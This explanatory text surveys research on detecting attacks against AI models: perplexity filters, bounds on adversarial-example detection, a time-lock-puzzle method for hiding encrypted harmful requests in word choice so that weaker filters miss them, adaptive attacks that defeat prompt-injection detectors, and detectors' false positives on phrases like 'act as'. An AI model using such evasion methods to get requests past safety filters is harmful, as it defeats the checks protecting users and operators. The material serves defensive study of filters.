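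How much harm false alarms do depends on how the system handles flagged messages. Blocking all 10,089 would annoy thousands of people. If staff reviewed them instead, they would have to read about 112 messages for every real attack. Sending them to a slower, more accurate classifier would be much cheaper, which is the idea behind the two-stage version of Constitutional Classifiers.

### Filters that flag improbable text

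A perplexity filter is an anomaly detector for text. It uses a language model to calculate how probable each token is, given the tokens before it. If the text has n tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity under a language model is above a chosen threshold. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 500, the perplexity would be 500. The filter works well against automated attacks that produce strings of unrelated words.

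It works much less well when the attack is readable. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, compared prompts designed to make image generators draw things that developers had tried to remove from them. They measured perplexity and also ran a separate gibberish detector:

| Prompts | Average perplexity | Flagged as gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish attack | 4,736 | 100% |
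| Readable attack, first version | 653 | 33% |
| Readable attack, second version | 569 | 26% |
| Reference prompts | 505 | 51% |

A threshold between 653 and 4,736 could separate the typical gibberish prompt from the others. A threshold is unlikely to separate the readable attacks from the reference prompts as cleanly, although the averages do not show how much the two groups overlap. The gibberish detector did worse than chance on the readable attacks, because it flagged a smaller share of them than of the reference prompts.

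The 51 per cent is not a normal false positive rate, because the reference prompts came from a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and image prompts are often lists of descriptive words rather than sentences. But the comparison shows that a filter loses information when it reduces a whole text to one number, since two kinds of prompt can ask for very different things and still have similar perplexities.

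### Detecting altered images is about as hard as classifying them

Detectors look for some trace that distinguishes altered images from natural ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports ways around ten of these detectors and concludes that the supposed traces are not inherent to adversarial examples.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this kind of detection is closely tied to the original problem of classifying altered images correctly. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly, and gives every image within distance ε of x either the correct label or a rejection. Anyone with this detector can build a classifier that labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly, without rejecting any:

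1. Give the altered image x̂ to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of ε. So if computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject an image at most doubles the size of the changes a defence can handle.

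In practice, searching all the images within ε/2 is far too slow for a neural network, so the theorem is more useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector was claimed to handle 75 per cent of images correctly at an l2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier that is right on 75 per cent of images at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier was right on 30 per cent.

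Tramèr doubts that slow classifiers can be that much more robust, though it is possible. A shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing does. A likelier explanation is that most of the detectors' developers had tested only fixed attacks. Defences with mathematical certificates, which cannot overstate their robustness in this way, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier handled 39 per cent of images at one distance, and a certified detector handled 37 per cent at twice that distance.

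The theorem shows that a very good detector would also be a breakthrough in classification, at least in principle, but it does not rule out good detectors. The proof assumes that the attacker starts from a known image and stays within ε of it, so the theorem does not apply to an unaltered photograph or a routine email. The proof also assumes a measure of distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the usual way of measuring the size of stickers placed on an image does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover them either.

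### Filters weaker than the model they protect

The detection bound assumes a detector has unlimited computing time. A real filter has to use much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this can leave the filter unable to detect some attacks, even when attacks and harmless prompts are statistically far apart.

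The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In one version, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to square a number t times in succession, and extra processors do not help.

The attack hides a harmful request in a prompt's choice of words. A program can write harmless prompts by using random bits to choose each word, and someone who knows the program can work backwards from the words to the bits. The attacker replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and an encrypted request that only the puzzle's solution can unlock. Encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key, so the resulting prompt looks like any other from the program. A model built for the purpose recovers the bits, solves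 the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that runs significantly faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle. It can therefore catch these prompts hardly more often than it flags the program's harmless ones. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles really are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.
- There are many possible harmless prompts, and the filter has to let most of them through.
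- The filter cannot see the model's weights or internal calculations.
- The model decodes hidden requests.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because an ordinary model would answer the harmless text. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had considered theoretical until a 2016 attack used it to steal more than $60 million.

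A filter that rewords every prompt could destroy a message hidden in the exact choice of words, but Ball and colleagues show that this can also fail if a hidden watermark survives the rewording. They also construct a case in which no efficient filter can recognise harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model. In that case, whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden inside it, so the result is most relevant to answers whose consequences are very hard to predict.

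Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that some models exist which no filter outside the model can protect. This is narrower than their conclusion that no such filter can make a model safe. A filter can still catch harmful requests that nobody has hidden in this way. The main theorem also does not rule out filters as capable as the model, or probes that read its internal activations, as the newest Constitutional Classifiers do. It does not cover defences such as CaMeL, which limit what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks.

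### Attackers who adapt to the filter

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

Four of the defences were filters meant to detect prompt injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded between 0 and 28 per cent of the time against these filters. Adapted attacks succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the fourth.

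The study reports how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete, but not the filters' false positive rates. Without a filter, the agent completed 74 per cent. The filter that resisted attacks best reduced this to 39 per cent. The one that interfered least left it at 72 per cent but let 94 per cent of the adapted attacks through.

Many of the successful instructions resembled routine office messages. Nasr and colleagues argue that the filters, especially without more context, could only have flagged these instructions by also flagging many more harmless messages, which is the trade-off in the detection bound.

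The test favoured the attackers in some ways, because their automated search could use each filter's confidence score and try up to 800 times, though successful searches typically took between 21 and 46 attempts. Across 29 combinations of task, model and defence, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants found at least one successful attack in every case. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

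### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, concentrated on false positives. They collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, give instructions or mention how AI models work. Public collections supplied 872 of these, and the researchers wrote the other 600 to be especially misleading. The table shows how often each detector caught attacks in an ordinary test and how often it flagged the difficult harmless prompts:

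| Detector | Attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained for the study | about 99% | 38.3% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the study | about 99% | 47.0% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |

The first two detectors wrongly flagged only 1.2 and 2.5 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts, but they had an advantage in this test because they had trained on similar data. Someone who tested only on those prompts would miss how badly the detectors handle questions about security.

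At least some of the errors occur because detectors rely on particular words or phrases as shortcuts. The simplest detector in the study scores a prompt by adding up a weight for each word, and it gave high weights to words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden". It put the probability of an attack at 85 per cent for a user who asked for help in making a legal research tool resist manipulation. The neural detectors may use similar shortcuts. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1 per cent of the public prompts that contained phrases such as "act as" or "imagine you are", but only 24.7 per cent of the rest.

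A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. DeBERTa-v3 wrongly gave about a third of the difficult prompts a probability of at least 90 per cent. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept a combined score for catch rate and precision at 0.95 or higher, and the lowest average false positive rate on the public prompts was still 22.6 per cent.

The researchers also trained the detector on 419 harmless prompts that contained security language. Its false positive rate fell from 48.1 to 0.1 per cent on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 per cent on the public prompts. The detector seems to have learned only what the researchers' own prompts had in common.

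These difficult prompts are not typical traffic, so a real service would have a lower false positive rate. But even at the rate for ordinary prompts, Shire and Kim calculate that only 7 per cent of DeBERTa-v3's alarms would be real if there were 999 harmless prompts for every attack. Their attacks were also fixed in advance, so the catch rates are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against attackers who adapt. Even among these fixed attacks, DistilBERT caught only 43.5 per cent of those phrased in the language of computer code.

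### A test with public-service traffic

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested detectors for Singapore's government chatbots. They selected 770 harmless messages from real traffic, including some that resembled attacks, and automatically generated 159 attacks on the chatbots.

Besides specialised filters, they tried general-purpose language models as judges. A judge reads the whole conversation and sets aside any fictional or academic framing to identify the underlying request. It then gives a draft verdict, looks for mistakes in it and makes a final decision. The false positive rates in this table follow from the catch rates and precision that the study reports:

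| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 91.8% | 4.8% | 2.02 |

The small filters were fast but missed most of the attacks. ProtectAI caught less than half the share it caught in Shire and Kim's test, which shows how much a catch rate depends on the choice of attacks.

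The detection bound does not explain these misses. Gemini 3 Flash's catch rate was 87 percentage points higher than its false positive rate, so the distance between these attacks and the harmless messages must have been about 0.87 or more. The messages contained enough information for the small filters to do much better. A more capable detector can help a great deal, as long as the attacks still differ from normal messages. The attacks in this test targeted the chatbots and did not adapt to the judges, so a determined attacker might make the distance smaller.

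Singapore's government uses the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite judge on live traffic. At the rates in the table, the judge would raise about 87 real alarms and 39,000 false ones in a million messages containing 100 attacks. The true number of false alarms is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included misleading messages in the test. GPT-5.1 would raise about 3,900 false alarms, but this estimate is based on only three errors in 770 messages. Users would also notice GPT-5.1's four-second delay in a live chat.

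Le and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges, with little benefit. The best combination of three raised the combined score for catch rate and precision from 0.880, for GPT-5.1 alone, to 0.901, and every combination of four did worse than the best three judges within it. Judges that read the same conversation can correct some of one another's mistakes, but the detection bound for that conversation still limits their combined verdict. To raise the bound, an operator would have to give them new information, such as the user's earlier conversations.
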